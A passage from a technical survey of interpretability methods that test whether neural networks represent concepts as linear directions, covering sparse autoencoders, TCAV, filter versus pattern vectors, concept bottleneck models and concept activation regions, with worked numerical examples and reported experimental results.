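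Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of them at or near random values. One version froze the dictionary, another required its vectors to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and a third froze the encoder's weights. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. A vector can meet the 0.8 limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its start, whereas two random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of one of these models typically have a similarity of about 0.02. That version can therefore learn a good deal, and the versions with a frozen dictionary or encoder are cleaner controls. Even so, good scores on the usual tests don't show that training has found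 the model's own directions.

The scores are also unreliable evidence of what a network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common scores don't always separate a trained language model from one with random weights, perhaps because a random network preserves sparse structure already in the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its random starting weights, and that features found in only one run are often interpretable too. Many different sets of directions can therefore look meaningful to people.

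For image models, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the usual measures agree with each other. For one measure, which they checked in a user study, they had a language model infer a feature's meaning from captions of image patches and then predict how strongly the feature would respond to other patches. This measure didn't correlate with sparsity, reconstruction quality or how close the dictionary vectors were to perpendicular, and those didn't correlate with one another either. They conclude that sparse, nearly perpendicular directions may be necessary for the hypothesis but aren't sufficient, since nothing in those conditions makes the directions match human concepts.

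### Writing a concept and reading it

A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ that detects it and a column of $V$ that adds it to the reconstruction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that linear concepts need such a pair in general. They start from a model that earlier researchers had proposed,

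$$h=\alpha s+\beta d,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the concept, $s$ is the *encoding direction* that writes it into the activations, and $d$ is a distractor, some unrelated variation with strength $\beta$. To read $\alpha$ back, one needs a *decoding direction* $w$ with $w\cdot s=1$ and $w\cdot d=0$, so that $w\cdot h=\alpha$.

Let $s=(0.6,0.8)$ stand for stripes, as in the cup example, and let $d=(1,0)$ stand for brightness. The two conditions give $w=(0,1.25)$, which differs from $s$. A picture with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=2$ has the activations $(5,4)$. Its dot product with $w$ is 5, the correct strength, but its dot product with $s$ is 6.2, because that also includes some of the brightness. However, $w$ is the wrong direction for adding stripes, because a step of $(0,1)$ along it equals $1.25s-0.75d$, which makes the picture darker as well as more striped. TCAV uses CAVs as steps,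 even though they come from a classifier and are therefore decoding directions.

If the reading $z=w\cdot h$ is accurate, the encoding direction follows from the data:

$$\hat s=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[h,z]}{\mathrm{var}[z]}.$$

This works because brightness varies independently of stripes in the model. If striped things also tend to be bright, $\hat s$ includes some of $d$, the same problem as with the zebras on grass. For a concept that is either present or absent, using the labels as $z$ reduces the formula to the difference between the two groups' average activations. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds its concept vectors this way, using another model to mark the regions that show a concept such as "yellow beak". The negative examples are regions showing other concepts, so the vectors, like relative CAVs, depend on which other concepts are in the set.

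Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both the direction that detects a concept and the direction that encodes it, without labels. They cluster activations by direction to find the detectors, estimate the encoding directions from them, and use the rest of the network to favour concepts that influence its predictions. On artificial data the method recovered the true pairs, and in real image networks it often scored substantially better on interpretability than PCA and NMF. It assumes more than most of these methods, since concepts must be both encoded and detected linearly. A user can find where a concept appears in an image with the detector and test its effect on the output with the encoding direction.

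### Building concepts into the network

*Concept whitening*, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, changes the network instead of searching it for concept directions. It replaces one normalisation layer with a step that makes the activations uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. The step then rotates the activations so that examples of each chosen concept score as high as possible on an axis reserved for that concept. Training continues with this step in place, so a single unit's axis comes to represent a concept such as "striped".

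Whitening also makes the directions for reading and writing a concept the same. For a decoding direction $w$, the formula above gives $\hat s=\Sigma w/(w^{\top}\Sigma w)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. After whitening, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so $\hat s$ points along $w$. But the method assumes that the concepts fit on perpendicular, uncorrelated axes, which is awkward for pairs like "bed" and "bedroom" that usually occur together.

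A *concept bottleneck model* makes its prediction from concepts alone. A concept encoder turns the picture into a list of concept scores, and a classifier sees only that list. People can inspect the scores and correct any that are wrong. Early versions needed training pictures with labels for every concept. *Post-hoc* versions take an existing network and compute each score by projecting its activations onto a CAV. More recent versions use a language model to generate the concepts and take the scores from a vision–language model, which places pictures and text in a shared space. The post-hoc versions and many of the recent ones use a linear encoder, so they assume that each concept can be read from the activations with a linear function.

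### When the concept layer does no work

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this design can defeat its own purpose. If $f(x)$ is the vector of activations, the concept scores are $W_cf(x)$ and the class scores are

$$W_f\big(W_cf(x)\big)=(W_fW_c)f(x)=Wf(x).$$

This is an ordinary linear probe, a single linear classifier on the activations. Suppose there are two activations and the best zebra classifier has weights $(3,1)$. If the "striped" score has weights $(1,0)$ and the "four-legged" score has weights $(0,1)$, the classifier multiplies the scores by 3 and 1. Replacing these concepts with two meaningless strings whose scores have weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ leaves every prediction the same, because multiplying the new scores by 2 and 1 gives $2(1,1)+(1,-1)=(3,1)$.

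Tapli and colleagues say that the concept set makes no difference to such a model. The equation supports this only if the concepts provide enough independent directions, since information would be lost if two concepts shared a direction. A long list of random strings seems to provide enough. A linear model correctly classified over 85% of pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, whether its concepts were random strings or words about Roman law. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the named concepts have directions in the network, or that the prediction depends on their meaning.

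To fix this, they add a ReLU inside the concept encoder, which becomes $W_2\max(0,W_1f(x))$. They train the encoder to reproduce the vision–language model's scores and then train the final classifier on its output. With random strings as concepts, accuracy on the 100 classes fell by roughly 25 points and varied much more from run to run. Even with sensible concepts, the non-linear model was less accurate than a linear probe, at 82.27% against 91.30%. Training it to imitate that probe raised its accuracy to 85.47%. With the best combination of image encoder and vision–language model, the gap shrank to 96.14% against 96.56%.

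The ReLU doesn't fully remove the problem, however. The class scores are now

$$W_fW_2\max\big(0,W_1f(x)\big),$$

and $W_f$ and $W_2$ still merge into one matrix. The classifier is in effect a linear probe on the encoder's hidden units, which have learned to predict the concept scores. That would explain why meaningless concepts now hurt, since they teach the hidden units less about the classes. It would also explain why the model with random strings still gets about 60% right, when guessing would give 1%. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that information about the classes may still leak through the concept scores.

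They also propose comparing concept sets before any training, by measuring the entropy of a picture's similarity scores over its 100 best-matching concepts. A perfectly even spread gives 4.61, and a lower entropy means that a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet classes, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller for bird species, with 4.31 for relevant concepts and 4.49 for Roman law.

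### Recent methods that start from linearity

By 2026, researchers often state the linear assumption as a premise. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, explicitly rely on the linear representation hypothesis to explain image classifiers. To get a vector for a concept, they describe it in several captions, run these through CLIP, a vision–language model, and average the results. A learned linear map connects the classifier's activations with CLIP's. They erase concepts from the activations to find the smallest sets of concepts that suffice for a prediction, or whose removal changes it. For some pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was enough for the classifier's prediction.

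This method assumes that concepts have directions, that a linear map preserves those directions between models, and that erasing one concept doesn't change the others, though Canizales and colleagues note that in practice it can. The "harbour" vector comes from CLIP's text encoder, so it may represent things that appear with harbours in captions, such as water, rather than what the classifier uses.

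In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) write that "it is commonly accepted that high-level concepts are represented linearly". They work with models that answer questions about pictures, in which an image encoder passes vectors to a language model. They ask a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" and compute gradients, which measure how the language model's answer responds to small changes in the image vectors. They average these gradients over a few pictures to get one linear map, which gives a direction for every possible one-word answer.

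With 16 pictures per concept, these directions correctly identified an object's colour from four options 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for ordinary linear probes. Adding the directions to the image vectors changed the model's answer to a chosen colour in 83.5% of cases, compared with 26.0% for the probes, which is good evidence that the directions influence the answer. But when answers were not limited to a fixed set, the linear map gave the same word as the full model only about one time in three for attributes such as colour and shape, so a large part of the computation is not linear.

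The directions are also gradients, so they are the most efficient way to change the answer, which is not necessarily how the activations change when a yellow taxi becomes a pink one. De Senneville and colleagues were surprised by how efficiently their method produces adversarial changes to the pixels.

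## Controlled experiments and repeatability tests of concept vectors

A method like TCAV works only if the concept has a direction and the fitted vector points along it. High classification accuracy doesn't guarantee that the vector does. Some researchers have checked this by adding a concept to images themselves and comparing the fitted vector with the change it should match. Others have refitted the vector with different examples, or in different layers, to see whether the result stays the same.

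### Filters and patterns

Suppose that the activations with and without a concept form two clouds of the same shape, each with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that $p$ is the difference between their centres. This difference is the concept's *pattern*. A *filter* is a weight vector $w$ that separates the two clouds as well as possible. One standard measure of separation is the squared distance between the centres after projection onto $w$, divided by the variance of each projected cloud:

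$$J(w)=\frac{(w\cdot p)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}.$$

At the maximum the gradient is zero, so

$$p=\frac{w\cdot p}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}\,\Sigma w,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad w\propto\Sigma^{-1}p.$$

The filter and the pattern share a direction if the activations vary equally in all directions, but usually not otherwise. Take

$$p=(1,0),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first unit responds to stripes and the second doesn't, but both respond to brightness, so their activations tend to rise and fall together. The separating weights $w$ are proportional to $(1,-0.8)$, which is 39° away from $p$. Subtracting 0.8 times the second unit's activation from the first's removes much of the effect of brightness, which reduces the spread of each cloud from 1 to 0.6 while leaving the centres one unit apart. If the clouds are normally distributed, projecting onto $p$ classifies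 69% of pictures correctly, and projecting onto $w$ classifies 80%.

Suppose a class score rises only with the second unit, so its gradient is $(0,1)$ for every picture. Stripes don't change that unit, so a step along $p$ doesn't change the score. A step along the filter, scaled to length one, changes the score at a rate of −0.62. Every picture then has a negative sensitivity and the TCAV score is 0, as though stripes lowered the class score. If the correlation between the units were −0.8, the filter would be $(1,0.8)$ and the TCAV score would be 1. The two cases have the same concept and class score and differ only in the unrelated variation.

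Filters are decoding directions and patterns are encoding directions, in the terms that Doumanoglou and colleagues use. *Navigating Neural Space* takes the distinction from neuroimaging, and credits a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues on how to interpret the weights of linear models of brain activity. It describes the two vectors as the results of opposite regressions. Let $A$ hold one row of activations per picture and let $t$ hold the concept labels. Leaving out penalties on the weights, the two problems are

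$$\text{filter: }\min_{h,b}\|t-Ah-b\|,\qquad\text{pattern: }\min_{h,b}\|A-th^{\top}-b\|.$$

The filter predicts the label from the activations, while the pattern predicts each activation from the label. With two groups, the pattern is again the difference between their average activations, so it can be computed without training a classifier. The paper also proves that correlated noise can make the directions found by logistic regression and support vector machines differ from the pattern, as in the example.

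Ridge regression narrows the gap by penalising the sum of squared weights. This replaces $\Sigma^{-1}p$ with $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}p$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the angle between filter and pattern falls from 39° to 22° when $\lambda=1$ and to 5° when $\lambda=9$. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and a strong enough penalty, ridge regression returns roughly the pattern vector, apart from its length. Two studies that report a CAV for "striped" may therefore have fitted quite different vectors.

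### Experiments with inserted concepts

Besides its proofs, *Navigating Neural Space* measures the gap in real networks, using three sets of pictures with known concepts. The first is a collection of skin lesion pictures, with a timestamp printed on 1% of those showing melanoma. The second consists of X-rays of children's hands, which the networks had to sort into five age groups, with 20% of the pictures in one group brightened. The third consists of computer-generated birds in ten classes. A single part defines each class, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all the other parts are random. Three kinds of image classifier were trained on each set: VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0.

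The researchers controlled the concept, so they could produce the same picture with and without it and subtract one set of activations from the other. They computed the cosine similarity between each true difference and the fitted vector, and averaged the results. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three sets, the pattern vector was closer to the true differences than the filter of a support vector machine. The filter was better at detecting the concept in pictures. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the filters closer to the true differences, but the pattern was still closer.

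This measure is close to what a pattern vector computes. If the two groups contain the same pictures with and without the concept, the difference between their averages is exactly the average of the true differences. The experiment therefore confirms that a classifier's direction can be far from this average. But the pattern vector's advantage isn't evidence that the concept has one consistent direction, because a difference of averages exists even when the individual differences point in many directions.

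The birds could be used to test TCAV because a network can only recognise a class by its defining part. The researchers measured how far each method's TCAV score was from 0.5, so the largest possible distance was also 0.5. Pattern vectors reached this maximum on all three networks. Filters did not reach it on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, where noisy weights at irrelevant image positions sometimes outweighed the real effect of a part such as the wing. On ResNet18 every method reached the maximum, although none of them located the concept well. The measure ignores whether the TCAV score is above or below 0.5, so a vector with a score of 0, which would wrongly suggest that the defining part counts against its own class, would also reach the maximum.

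The most practical test was the removal of a shortcut. A network that has learned to associate timestamps with melanoma will misjudge other pictures with timestamps. To correct this, the researchers trained it a little further with an extra penalty,

$$\big(\nabla g(h(x))\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $v$ is the vector for the timestamp and $g$ is the rest of the network. The penalty discourages the output from changing along $v$. The two-unit example shows why the choice of vector matters here. With the filter $(1,-0.8)$, the penalty is zero for a gradient of $(0.8,1)$, and such a network still responds to the concept at a rate of 0.8. With the pattern $(1,0)$, the penalty is zero only if the response to the concept is zero.

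The table gives accuracy on test pictures that all contain the inserted feature, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on ordinary pictures before and after correction with the pattern vector. The filters column shows the accuracy of the best of four kinds of classifier.

| Network | Inserted feature | Uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% | 78% → 78% |
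| VGG16 | timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% | 82% → 80% |
| ResNet18 | brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% | 76% → 75% |
| ResNet18 | timestamp | 54% | 60% | 73% | 84% → 76% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% | 79% → 74% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | timestamp | 55% | 55% | 61% | 87% → 86% |

The pattern did better in five of the six cases, and for timestamps in VGG16 it made a very large difference. These results are stronger evidence than the cosine similarities because they concern what the networks do. But the correction sometimes reduced performance on ordinary pictures, by as much as eight percentage points. For brightness in ResNet18, a filter worked better, and the researchers suspect other useful signals were correlated with the vector they penalised.

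Results were also weaker for features that occur naturally in the skin pictures, such as plasters. In VGG16, an attribution method assigned 51% of the decision to the plaster before the correction, 31% after correction with the pattern, and 43% after correction with the best filter. In the other two networks, the plaster had little effect on accuracy even before the correction, and the correction changed little.

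Filters remain the better choice for detecting a concept, for example in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model.

### Training a vector without the concept

Printing a timestamp on a picture changes nothing else in it, but photographs of cars usually also show roads. The difference between the average activations for photographs with and without cars then also reflects the roads, as with the zebras on grass, and collecting more such photographs doesn't fix this.

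Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far the things that appear alongside an object can explain a probe's accuracy. They trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. The probes fitted their training pictures perfectly, which is uninformative with so few examples in so many dimensions. On new pictures they were right 81% of the time.

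The researchers then tested each probe on more pictures without the object until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives. No cars appeared in the training pictures for the second "car" probe, for example, but these second probes still detected the original concepts with an average accuracy of 74%. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes owe much of their accuracy to spurious correlations.

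The accuracy figure shows that a probe can score well without examples of its concept, but the similarity is much weaker evidence, because the first probe chose the examples for the second. If the activations of pictures without cars scatter evenly in all directions, then for any vector $w$, the pictures with the largest projections onto $w$ have an average that lies along $w$. A second vector trained to pick them out will therefore point roughly the same way, even if $w$ is the right direction for "car" and roads play no part. The same selection would also make the second probe fairly accurate.

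Two other findings support the conclusion more directly. Images that the researchers generated to activate the "car" vector contained what looked like vegetation and pieces of road, which faded after the researchers subtracted the component that the two vectors shared. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of that drop may come from the test itself, since some objects fill as little as 1% of the picture, and a new background then changes most of the input. But such a large drop would be hard to explain if the vectors represented only the object.

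Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose using such tests instead of ordinary accuracy. They measure accuracy on new backgrounds and the share of a vector's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. The table compares three kinds of vector. The third, which they call a segmentation vector, is trained to reproduce the object's outline.

| Vector | Accuracy | With random backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
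|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

Pattern vectors do slightly worse than classifier vectors on every measure. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments with timestamps and birds, because the scores here measure how well a vector detects an object, which is what a filter is for, and not how activations move when the object appears. The concepts here also tend to occur with other concepts, which averaging is bad at excluding. If 99 of 100 pictures of cars contain a road, a classifier can learn from the exception, while the average hardly changes. Consistent with this, classifier vectors became more accurate with more training pictures and pattern vectors didn't.

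A further proposed measure is less informative. If some edit to a picture that shouldn't affect the concept, such as flipping it, changes the activations by $\Delta z$, the measure gives a vector $v$ of length one the score

$$1-\frac{|v\cdot\Delta z|}{\|\Delta z\|}.$$

The score is one minus the absolute cosine similarity between $v$ and the change. In a space with many dimensions, a randomly chosen vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any other vector and would score close to 1. All the vectors in the study scored above 0.9.

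Imperfect vectors can still carry much information about their concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores of their "dog" vectors for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With every method they used, a step along the vector raised the class score for dog breeds about 70% of the time, while most other classes stayed near 50%. However, several late layers showed no clear rise for dogs. The researchers attribute this to poorly aligned vectors, since dogs were probably no harder to separate in those layers.

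### Different layers, related concepts and image positions

*Explaining Explainability* examines this dependence on the layer in detail. Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers. Vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the same concept are *consistent* across the layers if adding either one has the same effect on the rest of the network:

$$f(h_1+v_1)=f(h_1)+v_2\quad\text{for every input.}$$

The output of $f$ must then rise by the same amount with every step of $v_1$, wherever the step starts. The paper proves that $f$ must therefore be a linear function, possibly plus a term that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$. A network is unlikely to satisfy that condition by accident.

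Additivity and a consistent direction can hold exactly in one layer and fail in the next, as the cup and shirt from the opening example show. Suppose adding stripes moves the cup from $(1,2)$ to $(4,6)$ and the shirt from $(7,10)$ to $(10,14)$, so that both differences are $(3,4)$. The next layer keeps the first activation and replaces the second with $\max(0,h_2-3)$. Adding stripes now moves the cup from $(1,0)$ to $(4,3)$ and the shirt from $(7,7)$ to $(10,11)$. The differences are $(3,3)$ and $(3,4)$, which point in different directions.

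Exact consistency is a demanding standard, and approximate consistency might be enough for TCAV, which only uses very small steps. For such a step, $f$ is approximately linear, with a matrix of slopes $J$. If $v_2$ were equal to $Jv_1$, the chain rule would give

$$\nabla g_1\cdot v_1=\nabla g_2\cdot Jv_1=\nabla g_2\cdot v_2,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the class score as a function of each layer's activations. The sensitivities would be identical. When TCAV gives opposite answers in two layers, the two vectors must therefore stand for different changes, whatever their shared label.

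The researchers found that a concept's influence on a class can change between layers even when probes detect the concept accurately in all of them. They trained a network on Elements, a dataset they generated of simple pictures of coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes recognised shapes with at least 93% accuracy in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes mattered for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones, although probe accuracy was at least 96% in every layer.

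Such contradictions are the exception. Across combinations of 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, an average of about 93% of the layers with meaningful results agreed on whether the concept helped or hurt the class prediction. In 14% of the combinations, though, at least a quarter of those layers disagreed with the rest. An analyst who tests only one layer can't tell which combinations these are, so the paper recommends testing several layers.

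A concept's vector can also partly represent a related concept. In one version of Elements, colours and shapes were independent, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In a second version, only triangles could be red, and the two vectors were slightly similar. When all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red, the vectors were almost the same. Even in the first version, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "green" and "blue", so it also represented the absence of other colours.

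This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores. In the second, "red" did too. The researchers call this misleading. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so they think it was unlikely to use colour. However, perfect accuracy only shows that the network doesn't need colour. When everything red is a triangle, red is good evidence for a triangle, and the network might also use it. Vectors can overlap because of how they were fitted or because of the network itself, and TCAV doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

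A concept's position in the example pictures affects its vector because a vector for a convolutional layer usually has a separate weight for each channel at each place in the picture. When all the example pictures had stripes on the left, the large weights were on the left too. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the vector for "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the vector for "stripes on the right" often scored no higher than random vectors. A test for stripes in general could therefore give either result, depending on where the stripes were in the example pictures.

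Drawing a map of the weights reveals the problem, and randomly flipping the example pictures reduces it. Another remedy is to use one weight per channel for the whole picture. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did this, the accuracy of their classifier vectors rose from 82.9% to 84.8%, and the share of evidence inside the object's outline rose from 16.1% to 18.6%. This remedy isn't suitable for concepts that depend on position, such as dark corners.

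### How many examples are enough

Even with the layer and the method fixed, a new sample of pictures gives a new vector. For pattern vectors, the spread has a simple formula. If $n_c$ concept pictures have covariance $\Sigma_c$ and $n_r$ random pictures have covariance $\Sigma_r$, then, as Schnoor and colleagues show in their 2025 paper,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c}+\frac{\Sigma_r}{n_r}.$$

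Wenkmann and Garreau study the second term because random pictures are easier to obtain than concept pictures. They keep the concept pictures fixed, increase the number $N$ of random ones, and measure variability as the sum of the variances of the concept vector's entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, this sum falls in proportion to $1/N$ for vectors from logistic regression, and they obtain similar results for support vector machines and differences of averages. Experiments with up to 300 random examples were consistent with these results in image, tabular, text, and image-text models.

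This is reassuring only about the random pictures. Suppose that both groups have the same covariance and that an analyst starts with 50 pictures in each. Raising the number of random pictures to 5,000 almost eliminates the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the total variance falls by only about half. The remaining variance comes from which 50 pictures of stripes the analyst happened to collect. Adding random pictures makes the vector more stable, but it can't correct a filter that points away from the pattern or a vector for "car" that includes roads.

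In a comparison on tabular data, concept vectors computed as differences of averages were the most stable for a given amount of computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this method, using as many random examples as possible, to anyone who needs the vector itself, for example to remove a bias.

### Counting signs

In most of their experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling, or never fell much, while the concept vector kept getting more stable. They attribute this to images whose sensitivities are at or near zero.

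A simple model shows the effect. Let a picture's true sensitivity be $s$, and let the estimate have normally distributed error with standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$. The chance that TCAV counts the picture as positive is $\Phi(s\sqrt N)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| True sensitivity | $N=10$ | $N=100$ | $N=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

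More data makes the sign of a picture's sensitivity stable only if the picture has some real sensitivity to the concept. The errors don't cancel out across pictures, because all the sensitivities are computed from the same vector. If a large part of a class has no real sensitivity to the concept, the sensitivities of many of its pictures can switch sign together, which makes the score jump.

Wenkmann and Garreau propose averaging the score over several runs, as Kim and colleagues did from the start. If the runs use independent random examples, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. They therefore suggest dividing a fixed supply of random examples among several vectors when a stable score is the goal.

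In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues dispute this. Dividing the supply leaves each vector with fewer examples and so with more noise. They prefer to put all the examples into one good vector and to change the score instead. Instead of counting a sensitivity $S$ as 1 or 0, they use

$$\Phi(\alpha S),$$

which is close to 1 for large positive sensitivities, close to 0 for large negative ones and exactly 0.5 at zero. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steep the change is, and as it grows the original count returns.

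In the cup example, a slight error in the vector changed a sensitivity from 0.07 to −0.07 and the TCAV score from 1 to 0. With $\alpha=1$, the two scores are 0.53 and 0.47, which correctly suggests that stripes have almost no effect. With $\alpha=10$, they are 0.76 and 0.24. The user therefore has to choose an $\alpha$ that suits the scale and noise of the sensitivities.

The smooth score is closely related to averaging. Suppose that a picture's sensitivity, measured with each of many small samples, is $s$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The picture then counts as positive in each sample with probability $\Phi(s/\sigma)$, so the average over many samples approaches this smooth function of $s$. Under similar assumptions, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of $\alpha$ for which a single vector gives the same expected score as averaging, with no more variance. With a second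 value of $\alpha$, the score is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

Both remedies address only random error. In the first example of this section, the filter had a sensitivity of −0.62 to a concept that did not affect the class score. Averaging over runs leaves the TCAV score at 0. The smooth score is 0.27 with $\alpha=1$, which is closer to the neutral value of 0.5 but still wrongly suggests an effect.

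### The choice of negative examples

A CAV depends on both positive and negative examples, but users often choose the negatives with much less care. *Explaining Explainability* gives a medical example, in which researchers trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and fitted vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate with random skin pictures as negatives, but 60% to 75% accurate when the negatives were pictures in which a doctor had marked the sign as absent.

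The better accuracy was misleading, because the vector for regular blood vessels now resembled the one for irregular blood vessels more than any other vector, although the two signs have opposite meanings. The researchers suspect that the shared negatives caused this. Both groups differ from pictures without vessels mainly in that vessels are visible, so the vectors may represent little else. The resemblance disappeared with random negatives. The researchers conclude that neither set of vectors can give meaningful TCAV scores.

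Yet the scores looked convincing, because they were mostly consistent across layers and irregular signs counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Without comparing the vectors, an analyst could easily have reported that the network uses these signs as a dermatologist does.

Negative examples chosen to suit the question can help. A relative CAV, which compares two concepts directly, is the natural choice for separating regular from irregular vessels. For "car", the negatives should include empty roads, so that a road no longer predicts the label. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest selecting difficult negatives of this kind, though they didn't test whether doing so brings a vector closer to its concept. The analyst also has to guess in advance what tends to appear with the concept, which is sometimes hard. In their experiments, for example, vectors for "building" often relied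 on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky tends to appear there.

The same freedom makes manipulation possible. Schnoor and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone can alter a concept vector to shift the sensitivities and move the TCAV score towards 0 or 1, without changing the network. They demonstrated this on a small image classifier and describe it as a worst case because they worked on the activations directly. A company that audits its own model could in principle use this method to make a sensitive concept, such as gender, look irrelevant.

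A reader can't detect this from the score, even if they also know the classifier's accuracy. To repeat the analysis, they need the layer, the fitting method and both sets of examples. They also need to know which other layers and negative examples the analyst tried.

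## Comparing a single direction with non-linear alternatives

If a concept has no single direction, better examples and a better fitting method can't fix its concept vector. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that there is little reason to expect a single direction. Training pushes a classifier to make its classes linearly separable in the last hidden layer, but "striped" usually isn't one of those classes, and the training objective doesn't require that a hyperplane separate striped things from plain ones.

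### Separable classes, inseparable stripes

Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate this with four classes, two striped and two plain. Suppose that a layer of two units places the animals at these points:

$$\text{tiger }(1,1),\qquad \text{zebra }(-1,-1),\qquad \text{lion }(1,-1),\qquad \text{cow }(-1,1).$$

A classifier can score each class by taking the dot product of the activations with that class's point. A tiger then scores 2 for "tiger", 0 for "lion" and "cow", and −2 for "zebra". The other animals also score highest for their own class, so the classifier makes no mistakes. A line can also separate each class from the other three. For tigers, the line $h_1+h_2=1$ works, because the activations add up to 2 for a tiger and to 0 or −2 for the rest.

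No line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A separating line would need $w\cdot h+b$ to be positive for the tiger and the zebra and negative for the lion and the cow. The tiger and the zebra are at opposite points, so $w$ cancels out when their two values are added, and the sum is $2b$. The lion and the cow are also at opposite points, so their values also sum to $2b$, and $b$ would have to be both positive and negative.

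A pattern vector does no better. The striped and plain animals both average $(0,0)$, so the difference between the averages is zero. With real pictures, sampling noise would make the difference slightly nonzero. Scaling it to length one would hide how small it was, and TCAV would still return a score.

Turning a lion into a tiger moves the activations by $(0,2)$, while turning a cow into a zebra moves them by $(0,-2)$. The permissive definition by Sonthalia and colleagues allows negative multiples, so stripes would have one direction here, even though no line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones.

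The example shows that separable classes don't guarantee separable concepts, but it depends on the layer having only two units. With a third unit that is 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows, a plane would separate the striped animals from the others. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last block and only 1,000 classes. If each class formed a tight cluster and the centres were in general position, a hyperplane could split off any group of classes, by the counting formula behind Cover's theorem. Finding that a concept is separable would then mean little, because "striped" and "has a name that starts with a vowel" would be equally separable.

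### Concepts as regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the hyperplane with a weaker requirement, the *smoothness assumption*, adapted from semi-supervised learning. They assume that activation space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and that nearby points in a densely populated area belong to the same region. The region for "striped" can therefore be several separate clusters.

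To find such a region, they use a *kernel* $\kappa(h,h')$, a function that grows as two points get closer. With $N$ positive examples $h_i^+$ and $N$ negative examples $h_i^-$, the concept's density at a point is

$$\rho(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i}\kappa(h,h_i^+)-\frac1N\sum_{i}\kappa(h,h_i^-).$$

With the kernel $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/4)$ and one example of each animal, the density at the tiger's point is about $(1+0.14)/2-(0.37+0.37)/2=0.20$. It is also 0.20 for the zebra and −0.20 for the lion and the cow, so its sign is correct for all four. This calculation becomes slow with many examples, so in practice Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector machine with a kernel, which can draw a curved boundary. The region on the concept's side of the boundary is the *concept activation region* (CAR).

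A curved boundary has no single normal vector, so they also replace the TCAV score. If $H$ is the concept's region and $X_k$ contains the pictures of class $k$, then

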